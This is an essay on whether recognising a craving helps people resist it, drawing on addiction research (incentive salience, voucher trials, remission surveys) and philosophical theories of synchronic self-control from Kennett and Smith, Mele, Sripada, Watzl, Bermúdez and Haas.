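A woman who is asked whether she believes it rained last week normally answers by thinking about last week's weather, not by studying herself. Her conclusion about the weather is also her answer about what she believes. Moran (2004), in *Replies to Heal, Reginster, Wilson, and Lear*, calls this transparency. It works only if her reasons determine what she believes. When they don't, she can still find out what she believes, but only by observing herself as a spectator would.

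An addict's craving isn't transparent in Moran's sense. If it were, the addict would settle whether he wants the drug by asking himself whether it is worth taking. He concludes that it isn't, but he still wants it. He must therefore have learned of his desire in some other way, though his knowledge of it can be perfectly accurate.

This could explain why such knowledge often seems useless. Jean-Paul Sartre described a gambler who has sincerely resolved to stop and then comes near the gaming table. He expects the resolution to hold him back, as if it were a barrier he had put up the day before, but finds that it has no effect unless he makes it again. If he only asks how strong his resolution is likely to be, he is treating his own decision as evidence. An observer could reasonably do that, but the gambler also has to decide whether to play.

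Moran says that transparency is an achievement that often fails, and that some situations require a spectator's stance towards oneself. A person with a phobia doesn't endorse her fear and can't reason it away, but she can take what he calls "external" responsibility for it by trying to manage it. An addict who knows his craving only as an observer could do the same, for instance by taking another route home.

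Webber (2016) argues that Moran's model can't cover desires unless people already have some other way of knowing what they want. This seems right, at least about cravings. A person usually feels a craving before she deliberates about it, and she may need to know it is there to deliberate well. Deliberation can then settle what she intends to do, but it may leave the craving just as strong.

### Wanting without liking

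In *The neural basis of drug craving* (1993), Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge proposed an explanation of how people could crave a drug against their own judgment. They distinguish *liking* something, which is the pleasure it gives, from a kind of *wanting* they call incentive salience, which makes a reward, or anything associated with it, grab an animal's attention and attract the animal. Their theory is that repeated drug use makes the brain's dopamine system over-responsive to drugs and to the cues that go with them, such as a pipe or a particular street corner. (Dopamine is a chemical that carries signals between brain cells.) Wanting can therefore grow while liking stays the same or fades. The change in the dopamine system can last for years after someone stops taking the drug.

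Much of the evidence comes from rats. Berridge and Robinson reported in 1998 that rats that had lost almost all the dopamine in the relevant parts of the brain stopped seeking food and would have starved without tube feeding. The rats still licked their lips when experimenters put sugar in their mouths, as rats do when they like a taste, so liking can survive the loss of wanting.

In a 2013 experiment, Mike Robinson and Berridge taught rats that the appearance of a metal lever meant a squirt of painfully salty water in the mouth, and the rats learned to shrink away from the lever. The experimenters then gave them drugs that create a bodily need for salt, which these rats had never experienced. The next time the lever appeared, the rats ran up to it and nibbled it. They wanted it as soon as their bodies needed salt, although they had only ever found the salt disgusting.

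Some evidence suggests that people, too, can want a drug without noticeable pleasure. Lamb and colleagues (1991) let men with a history of heroin use press a lever thousands of times to earn an injection. The men worked for a low dose of morphine even though they did not report feeling any effect from it. They mostly stopped when the injection was a placebo.

If this theory is right, a smoker's knowledge that she no longer enjoys cigarettes won't remove the craving, because the craving never depended on believing she would enjoy them. The theory also explains why cravings return in particular places. But these experiments show that wanting doesn't always match liking or past experience. They don't show that the wanting is too strong for a person to resist, since they tested rats, which can't resolve to give something up.

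Holton and Berridge argue in *Addiction Between Compulsion and Choice* (2013) that an addict finds it much harder than other people to abstain, but that it is usually possible. On their account, her cravings differ from ordinary desires because they don't respond to her beliefs about what is good or pleasant, and can persist long after withdrawal is over. But a craving doesn't make her act automatically, as a reflex would. While craving, she can wait, make plans and hide what she is doing. She can also resist by holding to a resolution, although this takes effort and may fail.

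The philosopher Pickard (2024) notes that most people would distinguish even a very strong craving for food or company from the irresistible kind that drugs supposedly produce. On Holton and Berridge's account, the difference is smaller. The drug user's craving may be stronger, more frequent and less responsive to her beliefs without being irresistible.

Addiction may also make a drive harder to recognise. In *Impaired insight in cocaine addiction* (2010), Moeller and colleagues had people repeatedly choose whether to look at pleasant, unpleasant, neutral or cocaine-related pictures. Afterwards, they asked each person which type they had chosen most and compared the answer with their actual choices. The participants were 16 cocaine users whose urine tested positive for cocaine, 26 who tested negative, and 23 people without an addiction.

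The users who tested positive were worse than the people without an addiction at saying what they had chosen, and they chose the most cocaine pictures. Among those who tested negative, the ones with poor insight chose more cocaine pictures than the others and had more severe cocaine use outside the laboratory. This could be because insight helps, because heavy use damages insight, or because something else causes both. The study is also small, and people who misreport which pictures they looked at may still know that they crave cocaine.

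### What vouchers and cash can do

Doctors can test whether addicts are powerless by giving them a reason to abstain. In contingency management, patients give regular urine samples and receive a reward, such as a shopping voucher, for each sample free of the drug. If cocaine users could not respond to reasons at all, these rewards should make no difference to them.

Rewarding cocaine users for abstaining makes a large difference. Higgins and colleagues (1994) gave 40 cocaine-dependent adults the same counselling and randomly assigned half of them to also receive vouchers for cocaine-free urine samples. Over 24 weeks, the longest period of abstinence averaged 11.7 weeks in the voucher group and 6.0 weeks in the other group. In the voucher group, 75% completed the treatment, compared with 40% in the other group.

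Silverman and colleagues (1996) ruled out the possibility that the vouchers reduced cocaine use simply by making people's lives better. They studied 37 patients who were taking methadone for heroin addiction and also using cocaine. For 12 weeks, one group earned vouchers for cocaine-free samples, while the other received vouchers on a matching schedule whatever their samples contained. Nine of the 19 patients who had to earn their vouchers stayed off cocaine for at least seven weeks in a row, compared with one of the other 18.

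Many patients in the voucher groups still used cocaine, and the benefits shrink when the rewards stop. Ginley and colleagues (2021) combined 23 trials and found that patients who had received rewards were only about 1.2 times as likely as other patients to be abstinent at follow-up, typically about six months after the rewards stopped.

A defender of compulsion can also accept these results. The orthodox definition only requires that the person couldn't have resisted *in the circumstances*, and a voucher changes the circumstances. The patients who abstained for a voucher may have been unable to abstain without one. This reply is fair, but it leaves the addict much less powerless than Frankfurt's. If a modest payment can enable someone to resist, his craving would not defeat every other desire he might have.

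In an experiment that Carl Hart and colleagues published in 2000, crack cocaine users living on a hospital ward smoked a sample dose and then chose several times between another such dose and $5, in cash or as a voucher. They chose cocaine more often when the dose was larger, and less often when the $5 was in cash rather than a voucher. Hart told the *New York Times* in 2013 that when he raised the alternative to $20, every participant chose the money, including methamphetamine users. They knew they wouldn't get it until the experiment ended, weeks later.

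Rats often choose an alternative to the drug too. Lenoir and colleagues (2007) let them choose between an injection of cocaine and water sweetened with saccharin, and 94% preferred the water. Many earlier studies of addicted animals had given them nothing to do but take the drug. Pickard's recent book, *What Would You Do Alone in a Cage with Nothing but Cocaine?*, takes its title from this situation, and Philosophy Talk interviewed her about the book in *What Is Addiction?* (2026).

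It isn't clear how far the human experiments apply to someone who is trying to quit. Hart's participants weren't seeking treatment. They had volunteered to live on a ward where they could get cocaine legally and safely, and refusing one dose there didn't mean giving up the drug. They also weren't in severe withdrawal. Krieger (2024) argues in *Torturous withdrawal* that the emotional pain of withdrawal compels much addictive behaviour and that philosophers have almost completely neglected it. A person who turns down a small dose of cocaine for $20 might not turn down heroin after two days without it.

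### Most people stop

The psychologist Gene Heyman argues that most addicts quit, usually without professional help. His evidence comes from surveys of the general population, whereas doctors mostly see people who seek treatment.

The largest of these surveys interviewed about 43,000 American adults in 2001 and 2002. Lopez-Quintero and colleagues (2011) used the answers to estimate how long people go on meeting the diagnostic criteria for dependence once they have started. Their estimates were:

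| Drug | Time until half are in remission | Lifetime chance of remission |
|---|---|---|
| Cocaine | about 5 years | 99% |
| Cannabis | about 6 years | 97% |
| Alcohol | about 14 years | 91% |
| Nicotine | about 26 years | 84% |

In *Addiction and Choice* (2013), Heyman analysed data of this kind and found that roughly the same share of those still addicted recovers each year, however long they have been addicted. If half of cocaine users recover in five years, that share is about 13% a year. Heyman thinks this counts against the idea that addiction is a chronic disease that steadily destroys the capacity to choose. If it were, we would expect recovery to become rarer the longer someone had been addicted.

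Critics object that surveys like this miss people who are in prison or have died. People whose lives are in chaos are also harder to find at home and less likely to agree to an interview. Respondents also forget or misdate past symptoms. And the diagnosis covers mild cases, such as a student who used too much cocaine for a year and lost interest when she found a job. Heyman replies that the number of missing addicts would have to be implausibly large to reverse the general result.

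Hser and colleagues (2001) found much worse outcomes in a very different sample: 581 men whom the Californian courts had sent for compulsory treatment of heroin addiction in the early 1960s. About 33 years later, 284 of them were dead. Of the 242 whom the researchers interviewed, 21% tested positive for heroin, about 10% refused the test and 14% were in prison. Doctors who work with people like these could easily conclude that addicts rarely recover, just as someone relying on household surveys could conclude that nearly all do.

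The household surveys show that many people who meet the criteria for addiction don't stay addicted, so "invariably, in the end" is a poor description of them. But the surveys don't show that these people could have stopped whenever they liked. A man who quits after five years may have tried and failed every month until then.

Circumstances can also matter more than resolve. Lee Robins studied American soldiers who had become addicted to heroin in Vietnam, and found that only 12% of them became addicted again, even briefly, within three years of coming home. They had left behind the cheap heroin, the war and most of the cues to use it, so crediting their recovery to self-knowledge would be rash.

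### Addicts who don't see the harm

Frankfurt's unwilling addict knows that his drug use is bad for him, but Pickard argues in *Denial in Addiction* (2016) that many real addicts don't know that theirs is. Philosophers find it puzzling that people keep using drugs despite the damage, but this is much less puzzling if those people don't believe the drugs are causing it.

This kind of ignorance is easy to fall into. To know that their drinking is harmful, people have to know what it caused, and they can't simply observe that. Scientists needed large studies to establish that smoking causes lung cancer. A heavy drinker who loses his job may blame his boss, and he may be partly right. He also has a strong motive to prefer explanations that leave out the drinking, since accepting the truth would be painful and would give him a reason to stop.

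In the American government's annual survey of drug use, more than nine in ten people who meet the criteria for a drug or alcohol disorder and get no treatment say they don't need any. This supports the idea that many people don't see a problem. Some of them are surely right, because their problems are mild and will pass. We shouldn't treat every disagreement with a diagnosis as denial, because a person who really had no problem could then never prove it.

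A drinker in denial can recognise his craving but, like the contented smoker, see no reason to resist it. We then can't learn from his drinking whether recognition would help him if he wanted to resist. Studies that count him among people who recognise an urge and give in will underestimate the power of recognition.

An addict may also recognise the harm in the morning but no longer recognise it by evening. Levy's (2018) "belief oscillation hypothesis", published in *Addiction*, applies his idea of judgment shift to such people. If Levy and Pickard are right about most addicts, people who clearly and continuously reject what they are doing, like Frankfurt's unwilling addict, are less common than the philosophical literature suggests. But they do exist, and neither denial nor oscillation explains why they fail to stop.

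### Resisting almost every time

Chandra Sripada's *Addiction and Fallibility* (2018) argues that an addict can fail to stop even if no craving is irresistible. She has a great many urges to deal with, and her self-control may be very reliable, but it isn't perfect. In laboratory tests of control, such as naming the colour of the ink in which a different colour word is printed, people make occasional mistakes even when they are trying hard. When an addict makes the same sort of mistake with an urge, she takes the drug.

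Suppose that she resists each urge with probability *r*, and that the urges are independent, so that the outcome of one doesn't affect the next. Her chance of resisting *n* urges in a row is

P(no lapse) = *r*ⁿ.

If an unwilling addict has 20 urges a day and resists 99% of them, her chance of getting through a day without the drug is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. Her chance of getting through a 30-day month, with 600 urges, is 0.99⁶⁰⁰, or about 0.2%. She will almost certainly lapse during the month, even though she could confidently expect to resist any particular urge.

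| Urges resisted | Urges per day | Chance of a clean day | Chance of a clean month | Average time to first lapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 20 | 82% | 0.2% | 5 days |
| 99.9% | 20 | 98% | 55% | 50 days |
| 99% | 5 | 95% | 22% | 20 days |

This explains some things addicts say about themselves. A woman who has resisted hundreds of urges and still lapses every week can truthfully say both that she is able to resist, meaning one urge, and that she can't stop, meaning a month of them. Similarly, a basketball player who makes 99% of her free throws can make any one of them, but nobody would expect her to make 600 in a row.

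The 0.2% depends heavily on the assumption that resisting one urge is independent of resisting the others. Suppose someone resists every urge in nine months out of ten, and only 90% of them in the tenth, perhaps after a bereavement. She still resists 99% overall, but nine of her ten months are clean. Real lapses probably do cluster in bad days and bad months. A lapse can also make the next urge harder to resist, or frighten her into being more careful. The 0.2% therefore illustrates how small failures add up, and is not a prediction about anyone.

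The model also has to account for the many people who stay off drugs for years. Someone who had 20 urges a day and resisted 99.9% of them would have less than a 0.1% chance of getting through a whole year. To have an even chance, she would have to give in to fewer than one urge in 10,000. More likely, people who stay clean have far fewer urges than they used to, because the urges have faded or because they avoid whatever triggers them.

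It is debatable whether Sripada's addict is compelled. She resists most of her urges and no one urge is too strong to resist, so she doesn't meet the orthodox definition of compulsion. But blaming her for each lapse as though she had made no effort seems unfair, since someone with the same self-control and one urge a week would hardly ever lapse. Burdman, in *Two problems about moral responsibility in the context of addiction*, separates the question of whether addiction *could* excuse someone, given suitable assumptions about the case, from other questions about using it as an excuse. On Sripada's account, the relevant details would include how many urges the person had already resisted, which an observer would rarely know.

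The same arithmetic can make a benefit from recognition hard to detect. Suppose that recognising each urge as it arrived cut this woman's failures from one in a hundred to one in a thousand. Her chance of a clean month would rise from 0.2% to 55%, which could change her life. But because she would resist 99% of her urges without recognition, a researcher would have to observe more than a thousand urges with it and as many without it to have a good chance of detecting the difference. A researcher who observed only a few dozen would probably conclude that recognising an urge does nothing.

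## If the drive is the strongest motive, what could oppose it?

The addict in Sripada's calculation resists 99 urges out of 100, but it isn't obvious how anyone could resist even one if acting on it is what she most wants to do at the time. *How is Willpower Possible?* (Sripada 2012) illustrates the problem with Sally, a dieter at dinner with friends. When the dessert cart arrives, she most wants a slice of key lime pie.

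The trouble comes from a principle known as the Law of Desire, which is close to the first of Davidson's three principles:

A person who most wants to do *A*, and believes she is free to do it, will do *A* if she does anything intentionally.

If Sally most wants the pie, by this law she eats it. She won't try to stop herself, because that would mean doing something she wants less. If she most wants to keep to her diet, she keeps to it and doesn't need willpower. So willpower seems to be either impossible or unnecessary.

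This is a puzzle about synchronic self-control, which is control over a desire while it is active. It is easy to see how Sally could have picked a restaurant without a dessert cart at noon, before she wanted any pie. It is harder to explain how someone who is already tempted can follow their better judgment. Theories of akrasia address the opposite problem of how people can act against their better judgment.

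One quick answer is to define what people want most as whatever they end up choosing. If Sally turned down the pie, then she never wanted it most. In *Self-control, attention, and how to live without special motivational powers*, Watzl replies that preferences are supposed to explain what people do, and on this definition they would only summarise it.

Knowing about her craving doesn't by itself help Sally resist it, because she can know exactly what she wants and why, and still want it most. To solve the problem, we first have to find something other than her strongest desire that can affect what she does. Then we can ask whether recognising the craving has any effect on that other influence.

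### Thoughts that nobody chooses

Jeanette Kennett and Michael Smith proposed in 1996 that resisting temptation in the moment isn't an action. Their example comes from Arnold Lobel's children's stories, in which Frog and Toad are eating cookies. Frog and Toad care more about their health than about immediate pleasure, but the sight and smell of fresh cookies are so vivid that their desire to eat another is stronger than their desire to stop.

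Kennett and Smith accept that Frog and Toad can't want to eat the cookies more than anything else and also want even more to stop themselves. But Frog and Toad may find themselves picturing the cookies as lumps of fat curdling in their stomachs, and no longer want any more. They don't call up this image in order to stop eating, so it can arise without a desire stronger than the craving.

Frog and Toad might seem merely lucky to have such thoughts when they do, and as Watzl points out, someone who leaves a cookie because of a sudden stomach ache hasn't controlled herself. Kennett and Smith argue that Frog and Toad are reliably disposed, by nature or through training, to have such thoughts at such times.

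On this account, recognising a craving might trigger the helpful thought, and Kennett and Smith list "a certain inward focus of attention" among the things that can change a desire's strength. But Frog can't use his recognition to resist. If he notices that he wants a cookie and no unpleasant image follows, he eats it.

The main objection is that willpower feels like something people do. Sripada imagines Frog telling himself to squash the desire with all his might, which would be an odd instruction if he could only wait for the right thought to occur to him.

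Sripada also cites several dozen brain-imaging studies. In a typical one, volunteers practise reinterpreting upsetting pictures or viewing them as a detached observer would. They then view new pictures in a scanner, with a cue just before each one to either use the technique or simply look. Stronger activity in a network in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, goes with weaker activity in regions involved in emotion and with lower ratings of distress. Since the volunteers learn which to do only moments beforehand, they must be starting the technique on purpose.

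These studies show that people can weaken an emotion intentionally. They are weaker evidence against Kennett and Smith, who deny only that people can do this when their strongest desire is against it. A volunteer in a scanner presumably has no strong desire to keep feeling disgusted.

### A command on the side

Alfred Mele wants to keep the idea that self-control is an action. In his example, Ian has finished eating and thinks he should get back to work, but he is enjoying the golf on television. He promises himself he will stop at the next commercial break, but he doesn't. Then he says to himself, "Get off your butt, Ian, and paint that shed!" He turns off the television and goes outside.

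Ian can't watch golf and paint the shed at the same time, so his desires to do them compete directly, and the desire to watch golf is stronger. But he can watch golf while giving himself an order. The desire to give the order competes directly only with a desire not to give it, which may be weak. Ian can therefore give the order while still doing what he most wants, and the order then changes what he most wants.

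It isn't clear that this gets around the puzzle. Ian gives the order because it will get him to the shed. If he would rather watch golf than paint, he should also want to avoid giving an order that will end the golf. Mele admits that Ian couldn't give the order if his desire to watch golf made him equally averse to giving it. But he thinks the aversion is often weaker than that, because of where Ian's attention is. Ian is barely thinking about keeping quiet, and when the order occurs to him he pictures his wife's surprise at a freshly painted shed.

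So Ian manages to give the order partly because he isn't thinking about what he will give up by obeying it. Sripada finds this backwards, since we normally suppose that willpower comes from taking more into account, not less. On this account, Ian also has to recognise that he is lingering in front of the television, or he would have no reason to order himself away from it. But if he recognised too clearly how much he wanted to stay, he might not give the order.

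Sripada's other objection is that the self-control Mele describes always accompanies some step towards giving in. He describes Mike, who has been terrified of dogs since a blond Labrador bit him as a child. Mike is on his boss's sofa when a blond Labrador walks in and starts pawing at his legs. His strongest desire is to run, but he judges that this would make a scene. He holds himself on the sofa for several minutes, without beginning to get up, until his boss takes the dog away.

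Julia Haas, in *Is Synchronic Self-Control Possible?*, thinks Sripada somewhat overstates this, because Mele can explain some cases in which a person never starts to give in. But she agrees that Mele has trouble explaining the length of Mike's ordeal. A command that changes what Mike most wants would end the temptation, but Mike is supposed to want to run the whole time.

Sripada's evidence that real people resist as Mike does comes from exposure therapy, in which patients with phobias face what they fear until the fear fades. He describes Paul, who is so afraid of heights that he turned down his dream job because the only way up to the office was a glass elevator. For most of each hour-long session, Paul's therapist keeps his distress at 70 to 80 on a scale of 100, and Paul must let himself feel the fear and stay where he is. After a dozen sessions, he climbs down the fire escape of a 20-storey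 building.

Sripada concludes that Paul's strongest desire throughout is to get away from the edge. The distress scores don't quite establish this. They show that Paul is very frightened, but he also came to be cured, and he may want that more. Someone who accepts the Law of Desire will say this is why he stays. To settle this, we would need to measure the strength of Paul's desires without looking at what he does, and a distress score measures only his fear.

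### Two sources of motivation

Sripada explains Mike's case by dividing the mind into two systems. The deliberative system produces judgments about what is best, all things considered, and desires to act on those judgments. The emotional system produces fear, anger, hunger and cravings. It responds automatically to particular things, such as a dog or a dessert, and its desires usually persist even when the person judges them unwarranted.

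Only the deliberative system can start an exercise of willpower. Whether Mike tries to hold himself on the sofa therefore depends on the balance of motives within that system. His fear may be the strongest motive he has, but it doesn't count for or against trying.

Sripada then has to explain how a weaker desire can beat a stronger one. In an ordinary contest between desires, he says, the stronger wins and the Law of Desire holds. But a desire can also set off a separate mechanism that suppresses its rival, and then the outcome depends on the mechanism's power. He compares this to a man using a forklift to raise a heavy load. The man's desire only has to be strong enough to make him press the button, and it would be silly to say that the desire lifted the load.

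Suppose Sally resists the pie on Monday. On Tuesday someone slips her a pill that weakens the suppressing mechanism, and she tries just as hard but eats the pie. Sripada thinks it would be plainly wrong to say that her desire to keep to her diet was weaker on Tuesday.

The forklift example shows how a weak desire could have a large effect, but not why Sally presses the button when she would rather have the pie. To explain that, Sripada relies on his claim that the craving doesn't influence whether she presses it. His best argument for this claim is that people use willpower to support their judgment against temptation, not to support temptation against their judgment. It would be comical if a dieter had to order himself to eat the cake to overcome his wish to stay on his diet.

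There may be exceptions, though. A teenager who thinks he shouldn't smoke might force himself through his first cigarette, holding back the urge to cough, because his friends are watching. He seems to be using willpower *against* his judgment. Sripada could reply that the boy has briefly come to think that smoking it is best, but he would need evidence for that.

Recognition has a clear job on the two-system account, as an input to deliberation. Mike can take his fear into account and decide to hold out against it. Sripada also gives three examples of how an emotional desire can win without counting as a motive against willpower:

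- Jill craves salty snacks every afternoon and usually controls herself. One day she has missed breakfast and lunch. She tries as hard as ever, but the craving is too strong and she eats a large bag of crisps.
- Mack, who shares Mike's fear, sees a Labrador coming down the street and runs away without thinking. If he had thought about it, he would have tried to stay.
- Jack knows from experience that if he resists a pie he will struggle for a while and then give in. To spare himself the effort, he doesn't try, and eats the whole pie.

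Jill, Mack and Jack could all describe their weaknesses accurately. Jill's self-knowledge doesn't make her strong enough to resist, and Mack has no chance to use his. Jack's leads him to give up, because knowing how strong his drive is gives him a sensible reason not to oppose it.

Sripada also answers the objection that Sally herself hasn't resisted the pie if only part of her mind resists it. He replies that people never bring all their motives to bear on an action. If a callous man forgets his wife's birthday, only his memory has failed, but we still blame *him*, because the lapse reflects what he cares about. Sally's resistance likewise reflects what she cares about.

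### Changing what one attends to

Watzl thinks Sally can resist without a second motivational system. He starts from the old picture of a charioteer controlling a team of horses, which stand for desires, and argues that there is "no more than horses". His example is Christina, who passes a pastry shop on her way home after an exhausting day. She has resolved to go for a run and then eat a salad, but right now she would rather have a cookie. His argument has four steps:

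1. A preference leads to intentional action by way of attention. To act on her preference for the cookie, Christina has to find the cookie, and something appealing about it has to stand out to her.
2. She can prefer the cookie to the run and, at the same time, prefer not to have her attention on the cookie.
3. If she acts on her preference about attention, she can intentionally break the link between wanting the cookie and eating it.
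4. If she does this because of her reasons for going on the run, she has intentionally controlled herself.

Some experimental evidence supports the first step. Krajbich, Armel and Rangel found in 2010 that when people chose between two images, how long they had looked at each largely predicted their choice, even after accounting for how much they liked each one. For the second step, Watzl describes a shopper who wants cookies more than laundry detergent. The shopper hasn't found the detergent yet, so he would prefer to be looking for it, but the cookies keep drawing his attention.

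If Watzl is right, the Law of Desire is false as a general rule, because wanting something most isn't enough to make a person act. Whether she acts also depends on her attention, which she can partly control. Kennett too came to explain self-control by shifts of attention, but she held that these are never intentional. Watzl finds this hard to believe, since anyone can decide to focus on the flute in an orchestra.

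Recognising a craving helps Christina resist it, because she has to know what is drawing her in to turn away from it on purpose. But she also needs to know *how* to turn away, as Walter Mischel's experiments with young children showed. The children could eat one treat now or wait and get two. According to Watzl, children told to rehearse "I will get two cookies later" gave in sooner than children given no special instructions. His explanation is that the rehearsal kept them thinking about cookies.

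Other instructions worked much better. Bermúdez (2021) reports in *The skill of self-control* that children who thought of a marshmallow as a fluffy cloud waited 13 minutes on average, compared with less than 5 for those who thought about how sweet and chewy it was. Children who imagined it was only a picture waited 17 minutes.

These results show that attention affects how long children wait. But the experimenters suggested thinking about clouds, so the results don't show whether a child who most wants to eat the marshmallow would choose to do so unprompted.

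Watzl's shopper differs from Christina because the shopper isn't looking for detergent *in order to* avoid the cookies. Christina has to turn away for the sake of her run, or her resistance would be a lucky side effect. But if she knows that turning away will cost her the cookie, her desire for the cookie seems to give her a motive not to turn away, just as Ian's desire for golf gave him a motive to keep quiet.

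Watzl replies that Christina doesn't attend to the cookie as a means to eating it. People who pick up a coin have to move their fingers in a certain way, but they don't usually set out to make those movements, and they can want the coin without wanting to make them. This reply works well enough when Christina isn't thinking about her attention, but it is less convincing once she is deliberately using her attention to stop herself from eating the cookie.

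### Many small acts, and the skill of choosing them

Sripada later came to think that people never control a craving directly. In *The atoms of self-control*, he says they can override only the response pulses it produces, which are brief pushes towards simple responses. He sorts these acts of overriding into three families: stopping a movement, directing attention, and keeping a memory or thought out of mind.

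In one task from the last family, people learn pairs of words such as "roach" and "ordeal". When they later see "roach" in red ink, they have to keep themselves from thinking of "ordeal". Like stopping a movement, this requires a separate act of suppression, not just the absence of a response.

So Sally can't simply make her craving weaker. She can look away from the cart, stop thinking about how the pie would taste, and keep her hand where it is, but she may have to do all of this again a few seconds later.

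This makes her resistance less mysterious, since she might easily suppress a glance at the pie even though the craving behind it is very strong. But she still needs some motive to keep suppressing one pulse after another, and the original puzzle was what motive could oppose her strongest one.

The pulses are so brief that Sally has no time to notice each one, identify it as part of her craving and consider what to do. If recognition helps her here, it probably does so by preparing her for the whole stream of pulses.

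Bermúdez objects that Sripada leaves too little for the person to do. On his reading, Sripada explains the choice between overriding acts by an automatic process that estimates which would be most worthwhile. Sally would be like a passenger in a self-driving car who picks the destination but has no control over how the car gets there.

Bermúdez describes Tom, who is saving for a house when he comes across a rare Burgundy on sale. Tom imagines opening the door of his new home, but he still wants the wine. He turns away to study his shopping list, but there is wine all around him. Finally he phones his husband, who stops him from buying it by telling him sternly that they have enough wine at home.

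Bermúdez sees self-control as a skill, like driving. A driver has a general intention to reach some place, forms more specific intentions as the traffic changes, and leaves the steering and braking mostly to trained routines. If the wheel feels wrong, she notices and responds. In the same way, Tom can use the feeling of effort to judge how demanding his present method is and whether to try another.

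Recognition plays a larger role in this account than in the others. Tom has to know that he wants the wine and keep track of whether his attempt to resist is working. In marshmallow studies, children who tried more strategies, and more varied ones, tended to be better at waiting. This supports the account only weakly, because a child who waits longer also has more time to try strategies.

Bermúdez doesn't really solve Sally's puzzle. He defines synchronic self-control as overcoming a temptation stronger than the commitment it opposes. He explains how Tom can manage the struggle well, but not what moves Tom to struggle if he wants the wine more. To explain that, he would need to borrow from Sripada, Watzl or Mele.

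### Perhaps the strongest desire always wins

Haas accepts the puzzle's conclusion. She thinks people can control very strong desires while they are having them, but never the strongest.

Her argument rests on her view that several systems in the brain compete to control action. She counts a deliberative system, a habitual one, and a hardwired one that makes animals automatically approach rewards and avoid punishments. Researchers can tell habit from deliberation by letting an animal overeat a food it has learned to work for, then checking whether it keeps working for it. The animal stops if it was deliberating and carries on if it was acting from habit.

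Each of these systems starts to evaluate the options and estimates its own accuracy. Once one wins control, the others shut down, and the person does whatever the winning system values most, barring accidents. Haas argues that because a losing system is no longer active, it can't override the winner in the way Sripada's deliberative system does.

This disagreement is partly about words. A system wins because it is likely to be accurate, not because it assigns a high value to something. So one of Sally's systems could assign a very high value to the pie and still lose to another that mildly favours the diet. Most people would call this resisting her strongest desire. Haas doesn't, because she counts only the values assigned by the winning system.

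They also disagree about what happens inside the person. If the losing systems shut down, it is hard to see why Mike keeps struggling for minutes, or why people in Sripada's eye-movement task start to look the wrong way and have to correct themselves hundreds of times. Haas could reply that the systems compete again at every moment. She also mentions that other researchers have proposed different rules for how the brain chooses between systems, and her conclusion may not hold under them.

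If Haas is right, recognition does nothing once a system has won. It can still be useful beforehand. She thinks people who understand how their own motivation works, including its limits, can plan accordingly.

### Which assumption has to go?

The psychologists Goschke and Job (2023), in *The Willpower Paradox*, argue that three common assumptions about self-control can't all be true:

- People recruit self-control intentionally.
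- A person is a single, unified agent.
- Self-control consists in overriding the desire that is currently strongest.

On their view, no coherent theory of self-control can keep all three. Kennett and Smith drop intention, Sripada drops unity, and Haas drops the claim that anyone overrides the strongest desire. Mele seems to drop that claim too, since Ian no longer most wants to watch golf by the time he turns it off.

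Watzl is harder to classify because he apparently wants to keep all three assumptions. They conflict only if something like the Law of Desire is true, and he rejects it. His theory is therefore consistent, but it works only if Christina's desire for the cookie leaves her free to turn her attention elsewhere.

Passing this test doesn't make a theory true, and more than one of them could be. Goschke and Job themselves distinguish several kinds of self-control process. Sally might be saved by an unbidden thought on Monday and by a deliberate change of attention on Tuesday. The accounts do, however, need different things from the way an agent is put together:

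| Account | What the agent needs |
|---|---|
| Kennett and Smith | A disposition to have opposing thoughts when temptation appears, without any motive to produce them |
| Mele | The ability to do something else while giving in, which then changes what the agent most wants |
| Sripada, two systems | A means of suppressing the drive, which the drive's own strength cannot keep the agent from using |
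| Watzl | A stage between wanting and acting that the agent can change on purpose |
| Sripada, brief acts | Ways of stopping a response after it has started to form, fast enough to use again and again |
| Bermúdez | Feedback on how well the resistance is going, in a form the agent can use to change method |
| Haas | Several ways of valuing options, and a rule that picks one of them before the agent acts |

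Sripada's solution to the puzzle requires that the strength of the craving not influence whether the agent tries to suppress it. Two processes could meet this condition while sharing most of their machinery, so even his two systems don't have to be in different places. Putting them in separate parts of the brain wouldn't be enough if the craving could switch off both.

On any of these accounts, recognition helps only if it also affects whatever resists the drive. If Sally's knowledge of her craving influenced only what she told her friends about it, she could describe the craving perfectly and be no better at refusing the pie.

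## Does noticing an urge make it easier to resist?

In a 1994 review, the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke asked what people need in order to correct an unwanted influence on their judgments. Awareness of the influence was only the first of four conditions:

1. The person is aware of the influence.
2. She wants to correct for it.
3. She knows which way it pushes her, and roughly how hard.
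4. She has enough control over her response to adjust it.

Suppose a teacher suspects she marks a favourite pupil too generously. She wants to be fair and knows she should lower the mark. But she can't tell whether her fondness added one mark or five, so she may take off too few or too many.

Econlib's *Overcoming Bias* (2010) quotes Wilson and Brekke's summary of experiments in which researchers warned people about a bias. Sometimes the warning removed the bias, and sometimes people adjusted too little. People can also adjust too much. Strack, Schwarz and colleagues (1993) exposed people to favourable or unfavourable words and then asked them to judge someone whose behaviour was ambiguous. Their judgments normally leaned towards the words, but leaned the other way when the researchers first reminded them of the words.

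A smoker doesn't need to know exactly how strong her craving is, because she can't overcorrect by smoking too few cigarettes. She mainly needs control, the fourth condition and the subject of Sally's puzzle. Wilson and Brekke's list also suggests that noticing an urge should mostly help people who were unaware of it. Someone who bites her nails without realising it fails the first condition, so noticing could help her a lot. A smoker who has felt the same craving every evening for ten years already meets that condition, so pointing it out again shouldn't help her much.

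### Everyday temptations

*Everyday Temptations* (Hofmann, Baumeister and colleagues, 2012) followed 205 adults, most of them students, in and around Würzburg, Germany. For a week, they carried a device that beeped seven times a day. At each beep, they reported any desire they had felt in the last half hour. They rated how strong it was and how much it conflicted with their goals, and said whether they had tried to resist it and whether they had acted on it. They reported 7,827 desires, most often for food, sleep and drink.

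People tried to resist 42% of these desires. They acted on about 70% of the desires they didn't resist and about 17% of those they did. Resistance failed more often against strong desires. Hofmann and colleagues estimated that people gave in to 26% of the resisted desires with the highest rating, which the scale labelled "irresistible", and to 11% of those rated one out of seven.

Hofmann and colleagues found that the more a desire conflicted with people's goals, the less likely they were to act on it. But once the researchers accounted for whether people had tried to resist, conflict made almost no further difference. Seeing a reason not to act seems to have helped only when it led people to try to resist.

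Very drunk people could apparently see the reasons and still fail. They reported more conflict than sober people did, but trying to resist reduced their rate of giving in only from 66% to 55%. They seem to have met Wilson and Brekke's first two conditions and lacked the control that the fourth requires. (People were sober about 92% of the time, so this result rests on far fewer reports than the others.)

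This study can't show what noticing a desire adds, because people could report only the desires they had noticed. They also answered all the questions together, so someone who had just eaten a biscuit may have been reluctant to say she had tried not to. That would make trying to resist look more effective than it was.

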